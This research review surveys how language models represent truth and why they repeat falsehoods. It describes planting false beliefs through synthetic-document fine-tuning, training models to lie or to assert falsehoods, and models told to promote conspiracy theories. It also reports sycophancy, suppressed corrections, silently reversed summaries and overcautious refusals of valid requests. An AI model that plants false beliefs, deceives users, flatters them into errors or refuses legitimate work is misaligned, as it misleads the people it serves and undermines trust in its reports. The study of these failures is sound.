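In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated one way that training on text can produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appeared near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps. Over a longer period it learned to separate true from false, which helped it to predict later words. Experiments with pretrained models supported the same pattern.

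Forum posts and health agency pages would produce similar clusters in the invented collection of vaccine passages. But a signal for "what a health agency would say" would help a model predict those passages as much as a signal for truth would, so this account does not show which one a real model learns.

### Truth, acceptance or likelihood

A probe might detect truth, wide acceptance, or how likely people are to assert a statement. Marks and Tegmark partly ruled out the last possibility. They trained a probe on text with no factual content that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. This probe did worse than chance on some sets of statements where the true ones were improbable. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", their largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country. The intervention results are less clear, because the direction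 for likely text also substantially changed the 13-billion-parameter model's labels, scoring 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

Separating them takes statements on which the candidates disagree.

| Statement | True? | Widely accepted? | Often asserted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
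| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humans have only five senses | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Lancet's retraction notice did not address whether MMR causes autism | Yes | Few people know | No |

Researchers could train a probe on ordinary statements and apply it to popular misconceptions and little-known facts. A probe for truth would classify the misconceptions as false and the obscure facts as true, while a probe for acceptance would do the reverse. Negated statements such as the one about Spain would help to separate acceptance from likelihood. The test works only if the model has learned the obscure facts. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concludes more generally that only cases where the properties a probe might be measuring give different answers can establish which one it measures, since ordinary tests on similar data do not resolve the ambiguity.

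The training labels also need care. Azaria and Mitchell's science statements included the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann point out is not unambiguously true. If enough labels follow common belief rather than truth, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

Testing a probe on misconceptions cannot show whether it tracks truth or expert acceptance, because experts are usually the people who identified the misconceptions. That would take claims that experts accepted and that later proved false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes close by using false claims that people believed in a past era. One probe separated these from false claims that people of that era did not believe. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's, so moving a model's activity along one direction would barely change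 the reading on the other. This is good evidence that the truth probe was not just detecting what people of that era believed. However, today's experts reject those old beliefs, so the truth probe could still be tracking present-day acceptance. According to the paper, its truth probes may also track coherence or likelihood, and may measure something different on plausible-sounding falsehoods.

A doctor using a chatbot may not care whether the model has learned that a debunked claim is false or only that experts reject it. The difference would matter if the experts were wrong or had recently changed their minds.

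Probe readings also change with context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that truth directions are sensitive to the text around a statement. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers fitted a probe to a model's first answers and left it unchanged as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the readings followed whichever answer the model settled on after the user's next message. If this holds for debunked claims, the probe's reading might change along with the answer when a chatbot gives in to an insistent user.

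A probe also may not carry over from one task to another. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), whose answer is "mostly not", cites researchers who found that probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on very different ones, and who concluded that models have several notions of truthfulness. Two-way probes are also limited because they can only place contested claims somewhere between true and false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) criticise existing methods more broadly and propose a probe with more than two classes.

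The hardest test is a model that asserts something it represents as false. Cooney trained 13 reasoning models to lie and confirmed from their written reasoning that they held the opposite belief. When models were prompted to lie, detectors based on internal activity or word probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the models trained to lie. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. It did better partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

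### Planting false facts

Another approach is to plant a false claim and see whether the model comes to treat it like the things it already knows. Slocum and colleagues call the degree to which it does so belief depth, and judge it by three criteria:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in related tasks, including ones several steps removed from it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F should use that figure when it writes software for an oven, and allow for the extra heat when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
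- Robustness: the claim survives direct challenge and the model's own scrutiny.
- Internal representation: the model's activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. They began with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim was true, including its background and consequences. A language model proposed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised them. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated contexts. Models adopted most claims after about 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Varied documents worked better, because models trained only on paraphrases could answer direct questions but used the claim less in other contexts.

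The 24 false claims ranged from plausible news to obvious nonsense. Telling a trained model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles only slightly reduced how often it asserted the planted claim. Longer reasoning did not help. A Qwen model that reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens changed sides while reasoning in no more than 10 per cent of cases. In general, the less probable the original model rated a false claim, the less deeply training planted it, which is consistent with the resistance of claims such as the inverse cube law.

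An ordinary truth probe classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It classified claims that came only from a persuasive prompt in much the same way, although models often abandoned these claims when argued with. The probe therefore could not distinguish a belief, as defined here, from a claim that the model was only going along with.

Slocum and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 facts to separate true from false, and tested them on the one left out. They included planted true facts so that a probe could not succeed merely by detecting synthetic training.

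| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the strict probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, in every case |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in three cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
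| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

If a probe can detect a false claim, that does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the researchers suspect that the probes picked up traces of those words. But where even the strict probes failed, there was no sign that a general marker of falsehood had survived the training.

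In one variation, every training document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. The notices weakened the model's belief in obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible claims, even though the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them. Much of the text about debunked claims also describes the claim at length and marks it as false somewhere. But real refutations usually give reasons and evidence, while these documents argued for the claim throughout, apart from the notice.

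The models also absorbed the false claims about equally well whether Slocum and colleagues attributed them to well-known institutions, invented ones, or nobody. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that models learned more from a reliable source. The results may be compatible, because the tags in Krasheninnikov's experiments predicted which definitions were accurate, whereas the names in Slocum's did not.

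### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for a signal of falsehood without training a truth probe. They placed a false fact in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and examined its activity with a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates at each layer which words the activity would make the model more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over the middle layers. The figures below come from the point where the model had just finished reading the fact.

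| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | False | 0.534 |
| Unmodified | True | 0.007 |
| Fine-tuned on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on documents about one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |

The unmodified model produced a clear signal for false facts and almost none for true ones, and training it on a false fact removed the signal for that fact. Another language model invented the false facts for the experiment, so there were probably few published refutations for Qwen to memorise. The signal more likely came from a conflict with other things Qwen had learned. For a famous debunked claim, the same words might appear simply because people so often call it false.

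The signal for other false facts was also weaker after fine-tuning. In a separate test, Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The unmodified model gave an average probability of 0.8 per cent that they were, while models fine-tuned on a single false fact gave 34 per cent. Planting one false claim may make a model less able to recognise others, which would matter for developers who try to remove knowledge from a model (unlearning) by overwriting it with falsehoods.

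Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model to accept any fact that appeared between special tags in its prompt. The lens readings for this model were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. They caution that a low reading could mean either that the model no longer treats the fact as false or that training has changed its activity so that the lens can't read it. They refitted the lens to each trained model and got the same results, which makes the second explanation less likely. But training did have some general effect on the signal, which fell from 1.74 words to between 0.31 and 0.34 for false statements outside the tags.

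The models' behaviour only partly agreed with the lens. After two rounds of objections, the unmodified model still asserted the false fact in 0.6 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for the model trained to accept tagged facts. But in the trained model, the strength of the signal for a particular fact did not predict whether the model would keep asserting it. The signal became moderately predictive after further training that rewarded the model for using facts without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training also makes their behavioural measure of belief harder to trust, since the model may only have learned to stop mentioning where the fact came from.

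The lens detected a sign of falsehood in prompted claims, whereas the ordinary probe in the earlier study classified such claims as true. The two studies used different models, and the earlier one used the most persuasive of 20 prompts, so the prompts may explain part of the difference. The tools also measure different things. Even when the signal is clear, a model may not correct the claim, as the cases of correction suppression in the next section show.

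### Training a model to contradict what it represents as true

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on a fact that conflicts with what it learned before, such as a change in the law. The model may then state the new fact while its internal activity still favours the old one. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that this mismatch was associated with bad behaviour on unrelated questions.

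The researchers started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, clearly represented as true. Most of the rejected facts concerned events after the model's training cutoff, so it had no belief about them to contradict. The candidates came from Wikipedia's current events portal, but the 12 include textbook subjects, such as mitochondria and the largest ocean, as well as news. For each fact, the researchers instructed the model to answer questions as if a contrary claim were true and never to admit that the claim was false. One such claim was that Britain voted in 2016 to remain in the European Union. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers alone.

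Afterwards every model asserted its false fact. To measure what remained of the true one, the researchers applied a truth probe to new statements of both versions and calculated

margin = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. Dividing by s puts all the facts on a common scale. Suppose that true statements score 2.0 on average, false ones 0.5, and s is 0.75. The margin is then 2, so the truth leads by two standard deviations. If training brings the averages to 1.1 and 0.8, the margin falls to 0.4. A margin below zero would mean that the false version had overtaken the true one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the margin after training the surviving belief in the true fact.

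The researchers also asked each model open-ended questions unrelated to the fact, and had another model judge whether the answers were misaligned (roughly, harmful or contrary to what developers intend). Models that retained more belief in the fact gave more misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

These figures are less precise than they look because they rest on only 12 facts. If the facts were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.93 for the second correlation and from roughly 0.85 to 0.99 for the first. However, the first correlation appears to leave out the fact about Pluto, and the model trained on that fact was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. The facts were also not a random sample, since the researchers chose ones that the model firmly represented as true. The results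 make it unlikely that the association is a coincidence among facts of this kind, but they don't show how strong it would be for other facts or models.

The correlation also cannot show that surviving belief causes the misalignment. Training a model to assert a more absurd falsehood might both leave its belief in the truth intact and teach it to be dishonest in general. A second experiment partly addresses this problem by comparing two kinds of training on the same fact. The researchers described a coherent world in which the false version was true, instead of instructing the model to be wrong, and then fine-tuned on the answers. These models mostly came to represent the falsehood as true, and they gave fewer misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 facts. This is better evidence than the correlation, but the two kinds of training produced different amounts of misalignment even at the same level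 of surviving belief, so something else about the training must matter as well.

Another reason for caution is that the probe may miss some of what a model believes. In related experiments, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on increasingly wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent. As the training answers got worse, the probe became less able to distinguish them from true answers, although the models still favoured the true answers on multiple-choice questions. But with the 12 facts, misalignment was highest where the probe separated truth from falsehood best. If the multiple-choice answers are the better guide to what a model believes, the models trained on increasingly wrong answers retained beliefs that the probe failed to detect.

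## Why models repeat claims they can identify as false

A chatbot may answer that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism and still write a leaflet that assumes it does. Fine-tuning probably explains much of this, because developers train chatbots to carry out requests and give answers that people rate highly. Either aim can conflict with correcting the user.

### False premises inside routine tasks

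Correction suppression occurs when a model corrects a false claim presented on its own but lets the same claim stand inside a routine task. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for this behaviour, using 300 false premises that another language model wrote and the researchers reviewed one by one.

Researchers asked models to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, although the car launched in 2012. In the isolated condition, models received only this request. In the task condition, the researchers added details about the user ("I'm a grad student"), the format or length of the answer, and how closely to keep to the task. They tried up to ten such versions of each request, and a language model judged whether each response corrected the error. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right date when it received the request alone, but described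 the car's public debut in 2008 when the request came with formatting instructions for a literature review.

The suppression rate is

premises corrected alone but accepted in a task / premises corrected alone.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the 300 premises when they appeared alone, but accepted 259 of those 289 (89.6 per cent) when they appeared within a task. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus corrected 296 and accepted 57 of those (19.3 per cent).

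| Model | Corrected alone (%) | Suppression rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7 | 19.3 |

Lack of knowledge does not explain the differences in suppression rate between models. GPT-5.1 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B corrected the same number of false premises when the premises were presented alone, but GPT-5.1's suppression rate was almost twice as high.

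A premise counted as suppressed if the model accepted it in any one of up to ten attempts, so these rates can be much higher than the rate for a single attempt. If a model accepts a premise with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 0.89 when p is 0.2. A separate test with one full task prompt per premise is a better guide to what a user would see after a single request. In that test, GPT-5.1 treated the falsehood as fact, with no reservation, in 30.0 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4.0 per cent.

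The wording of the task also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.1 accepted 0.7 per cent of premises with nothing added and 1.3 per cent when the user only described their background. In another test, every prompt set a length limit of about 50 words, and the researchers varied how strongly it discouraged comment:

| Instruction about comment | Accepted by GPT-5.1 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| No extra explanations | 18.3 |
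| No need to verify the basics | 61.0 |
| State it as fact, with no caveats | 90.0 |
| Ignore safety guidelines and do not question the premise | 38.0 |

The researchers suggest that the last instruction did worse because it triggered the model's training to refuse unsafe requests.

The main experiment is limited because its task prompts also discouraged unsolicited comment, in some cases with the words "no disclaimers needed". A model that left out a correction was therefore partly following instructions. But such instructions do not explain the whole effect, since adding only a length limit raised DeepSeek-V3.2's acceptance rate from 3.3 to 24.7 per cent. Lack of space does not seem to be the reason either, because in a related test the same model accepted more premises with a 3,000-word limit than with a 50-word limit.

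Few of the 300 premises were debunked claims in the sense used here. Many were wrong dates or invented products that had never been asserted widely enough to be refuted. In tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's acceptance rate ranged from 28.2 per cent for achievements credited to the wrong person to 68.4 per cent for nonexistent product versions. It accepted 43.9 per cent of false causal claims, the category closest to the MMR claim. Models may correct famous myths more readily, but the experiment did not test this.

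### What changes inside the model

Chen, Lin and colleagues tested whether the task prompts stopped Qwen3.5-9B from recognising errors, using 134 premises that the model had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted in a task. They compared its internal activity on the words of each false claim in the two conditions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was above 0.99 at every layer. The model also assigned the words about equally low probabilities in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.96 across premises.

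The difference appeared at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Activity there was similar in the early layers but diverged in the middle ones, depending on whether the model was about to correct the claim or accept it. In the early layers of the task condition, the model also drew only about 0.6 times as much information from the words of the claim, by the researchers' measure of attention. The researchers conclude that the model detects the error either way, and that suppression happens when it selects a response.

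The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. The similarity figures show that the task wording barely changed how the model processed the claim, but not that the model processed it as an error. All 134 premises were false, and true sentences might look just as similar across the two prompts. A truth probe or the lens that Sutradhar and Roger used would test this more directly.

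The researchers also tried to restore the missing corrections. With h standing for the model's activity at the end of a prompt, they calculated

d = average of [h(claim alone) − h(claim in a task)]

over 30 new pairs of prompts. While the model wrote its answers, they added 10 × d/‖d‖ to its activity at layer 11, one of the middle layers (dividing by ‖d‖, the length of d, fixes the size of the push). The share of the 134 premises that it corrected rose from 0 to 58.2 per cent. The starting figure was zero because the researchers had chosen premises that the model accepted, and the final one includes answers that only expressed doubt. In a small trial on 20 premises, a random direction produced corrections in 10 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for d.

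Since the steering taught the model no new facts, the model must already have had what it needed to correct many of these claims. But steering also lowered its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 77.6 to 61.0 per cent. A plain instruction to check the facts did not lower accuracy on that test, but it produced corrections for only 20.5 per cent of the premises. The main test contained no true premises, so it does not measure how often the steered model would object to true ones.

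### Agreement with the user

Models also let false claims stand because the user appears to believe them. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it can be hard to separate from obedience to a task. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, studied requests that involve some of both. They paired the generic and brand names of 50 drugs and asked models to write as if the names in each pair meant different drugs. One request, for example, was to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The same group had earlier found that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

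GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B refused the most, at 21. When the prompt explicitly permitted refusal, GPT-4o refused 31 and GPT-4 refused 32. When it also cued them to recall how the names were related, both models refused 47 and gave the right reason. Permission to refuse could not have helped so much if the models did not know the fact, so the first results mostly reflect a tendency to comply by default. These are old models, and later ones may have a different default.

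Chen, Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. When tested on 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs not included in the training, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100, up from 12 before, and gave the correct reason in 79. The training also made the models refuse some valid requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20, and Llama 3 8B with 12. The researchers consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but refusing anywhere near 25 or 40 per cent of valid requests would be a serious nuisance in a clinic.

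A user can also convey a belief in how they phrase a question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that models answered less accurately the more strongly a question took a false claim for granted. Reasoning before answering helped somewhat.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making chatbots friendlier makes them more likely to agree with users. They had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models on the result. The models answered questions on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories before and after this training.

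The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that models trained to be warm made more errors than the original models on all four test sets, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London") and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The paper gives the example of the debunked claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model replied that coughing was an interesting response to a heart attack.

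Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The warm models kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. The extra errors therefore probably come from a change in how the models answer users rather than a loss of knowledge. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues reported that standing instructions to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

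Developers may find it hard to remove models' tendency to agree with users if users reward it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in the journal Science in which chatbots were 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm an advice-seeker's existing view. Participants preferred the agreeable models even when the advice was bad. If raters have the same preference, training on their ratings will teach models to agree.

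### Models told to argue for conspiracy theories

A developer or user can also instruct a model to promote a false claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how such a model affects the people it talks to. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either for or against it. A fact-checking system classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

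The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Its arguments for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points and its arguments against lowered belief by 12.1, a difference small enough to be chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. It tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points.

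In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on.

| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to argue for the theory | Free to lie | Accurate information only |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief (points) | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Share of its checkable claims that were false (%) | 22.8 | 5.9 |
| Conversations in which it argued for the theory (%) | 97 | 85 |

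Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11 points.

The fall in false claims is some of the best evidence that GPT-4o could identify which of its statements were false. It made about as many checkable claims per conversation as before (12.0, against 12.6), so it had not just become vaguer. Another language model with web access checked the claims, so the exact percentages may be wrong. In many conversations where GPT-4o did not promote the theory, it started to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

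The model could still mislead people with true statements. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect on belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A system that checks claims one at a time would miss this, since each claim might pass.

The fourth experiment tested newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the participants it was supposed to persuade. The difference seems to come from how developers trained the models, because GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have had much more information than the others about chemtrails or the moon landing.

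After each misleading conversation, participants learned that the model had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. The researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, and people who encounter a persuasive chatbot outside the study may never receive a correction.

### Correcting when the task is to report

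Training a model to resist false claims can also make it omit or misreport them when it summarises a source. For example, a summary of Wakefield's 1998 paper would be wrong if it left out the link the paper suggested between the MMR vaccine and autism, or said that the paper found no link.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of documents to measure this. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the main claim, which agreed with what models generally accept in one and contradicted it in the other. Each presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked for one-sentence summaries and calculated

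gap = % faithful when the claim is accepted − % faithful when it is rejected.

All 22 model versions tested were more likely to summarise a document faithfully if they agreed with it, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarising about 99 per cent of the documents it agreed with and 66.7 per cent of the others. Within model families, larger models generally had larger gaps. On matters where models have no settled view, such as political questions, they summarised nearly all documents faithfully when asked directly.

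The total combines several kinds of unfaithful summary, and the models differed greatly in which kind they produced. On topics such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude Sonnet mostly failed by refusing, which it did for 46.6 per cent of the documents with rejected claims. A refusal is unhelpful but obvious to the user. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim without notice in 46.9 per cent of cases, so a reader would think the document had concluded the opposite.

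Tulu's developers have released versions from different stages of training, which helps to locate the cause. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model silently reversed only 6.2 per cent of these claims. The increase came in the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers. Zahraei and colleagues retrained a smaller model with pairs that favoured faithful summaries of claims it rejected, and its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Telling models to report only what the document stated helped most of them but made five of fifteen worse. One of the five had often added a separate note of disagreement, which the instruction prohibited.

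The researchers also tried 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Seven models summarised 37 to 46 per cent of them unfaithfully, almost always by softening the claim. I put less weight on this result because the scoring rules count phrases such as "according to the document" as softening, and many editors would call that ordinary attribution. There were also no matching accurate posts for comparison, so the result doesn't show how often the same models soften claims they accept.

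A similar failure occurs when a model has to report the user's own belief, as in the earlier example of the father who asks a chatbot what he believes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), which turns 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13,000 questions of 13 kinds. One kind has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true.

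In a later version of the study with 24 models, those released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The models tended to correct the user instead. When somebody else held the belief ("Mary believes that..."), accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent. The models could evidently represent a false belief as a belief, and had trouble mainly when the user held it.

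*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* attributes the problem to confusion about the task. The researchers tested ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. Models were 28 points less accurate on false claims than on true ones with "I believe", and 50 points less accurate with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims. The researchers then read samples of the models' written reasoning. When the reasoning included a check of whether the claim was true, 25.1 per cent of the answers about false beliefs were right, compared with 75.8 per cent when it did not.

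Varying the instructions confirmed that fact-checking was a cause of the errors. For "believe" and similar verbs, accuracy on false claims was 48.3 per cent with no instruction, 37.2 per cent when the prompt required a fact-check and 80.7 per cent when it forbade one. The models could do the task but often answered a different question. The researchers acknowledge that forbidding fact-checks would also stop a model from correcting a user who needed it.

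### When to correct without being asked

One reason to carry out a request as given is that users often know more about their purpose than the model does. A historian, a novelist or a content moderator may need a false claim reproduced exactly. A doctor's notes should record what a patient reported even if the patient was mistaken (a later section covers false advice in such notes).

Models also reject true claims as false. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for catching false assumptions in questions, and found that the methods that caught more false assumptions also rejected more true ones. On assumptions taken from questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 of 100 false ones, but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple facts from an online database, accepting 76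 per cent of the true assumptions. The researchers attribute the mistaken rejections to models rejecting whatever they cannot verify.

They also labelled 100 real questions to chatbots and found a false assumption in about 13. If V_F is the average quality of answers to such questions and V_T the quality of answers to the rest, overall quality is

0.13 V_F + 0.87 V_T.

Questions with false assumptions make up 13% of the total score, so a method that improves answers to them by a points and worsens answers to the others by b points raises the total only if a is more than about 6.7 times b. None of the methods met this condition, and simply answering the question scored best.

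That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If endorsing a false belief about cancer treatment does ten times as much harm as a needless correction, then a only has to be about two-thirds of b. Wang and colleagues note that false assumptions may also be more common in medical questions, which would lower the threshold further. This is the main case for correcting people unasked. The people who most need a correction often don't know to ask for it. For example, a patient may never have heard that Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same drug.

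The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a model can often do the task and add a correction separately. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary with a clearly separated disclaimer as faithful. They also accept that a model should intervene when a user asks for advice on what to do, rather than for a report of what a source claims. A summary of Wakefield's paper could report what he suggested, then add a separate note that the journal retracted the paper and later studies found no link.

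A separate note does not help when other people will read the finished text without it. If a user asks for a leaflet telling parents that the MMR vaccine causes autism, with no disclaimers, the parents will see only the leaflet. The model should probably decline to write it as requested and offer an accurate one, even though the user has asked for no comment. A novelist who wants a character to hand out the same leaflet has a stronger case for getting it as requested, but the model may have only the user's word that it is for a novel.

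## Testing with retracted scientific papers

In most experiments described so far, researchers wrote the false claims themselves or had a language model write them. With retracted papers, they don't have to invent test items. The journal announces the retraction, usually with a date and a reason, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the tester's view of the science. The date also shows whether a model could have learned about the retraction before its training cutoff.

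The usual source for these tests is the database kept by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. It lists about 61,000 retracted papers from 2010 to 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). *Predicting retracted research* points out that the database misses "stealth" retractions, which journals never announce.

Journals retract papers for many reasons, some of which leave the main claim intact. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tallied the reasons given for some 12,700 retractions. Notices cited errors or unreliable results in 27 per cent of cases, paper mills (businesses that sell manufactured papers) or manipulated peer review in 22 per cent, plagiarism in 11 per cent and duplicate publication in 10 per cent.

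### Why models may never learn of a retraction

Many journals publish the retraction notice as a separate article. Unmarked copies of the original paper may also remain on preprint servers and personal websites. Publishers use labels such as "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern", and MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that they attach the same label for very different reasons.

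Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers that developers use to train language models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them. He checked a sample of 145 and found that for 79 per cent, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A model trained only on peS2o could not learn that those papers had been retracted. Commercial models also train on news and web pages, which cover famous retractions but probably few of the others.

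Later papers add to the problem by citing retracted work. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier and looked them up in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. It listed 397 of them, and 53 per cent of those had been cited a year or more after retraction. The median paper had only one such citation, while a single paper had 637 of the total of 2,210. The problem can be worse within a particular field. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* covers 887 papers on microRNA, a class of molecules that regulate genes. Researchers went on citing about 70 per cent of these papers after retraction, and they cited about 30 per cent of them more often than before.

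A related experiment by Gracia suggests that models can't recognise a correction from the text alone. He took 59 corrections to European Union laws and showed five models each original passage beside the corrected one. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and the later one was marked as a correction, those four chose correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. The label made this test easy by nearly revealing the answer, and the result does not show whether labels in training text would work as well.

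### Will a model mention a retraction unasked?

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade research papers, a task in which a careful reader would certainly mention a retraction. They started with 56,705 papers that journals had retracted or others had seriously questioned, and chose 217 that had received the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. They gave the model each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to grade the research on the scale that Britain uses to assess its universities.

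None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. On average, 73 per cent of the papers scored between 3* ("internationally excellent") and 4* ("world leading"). The training cutoff explains little of this, because only eight of the 217 papers first drew serious criticism after that date.

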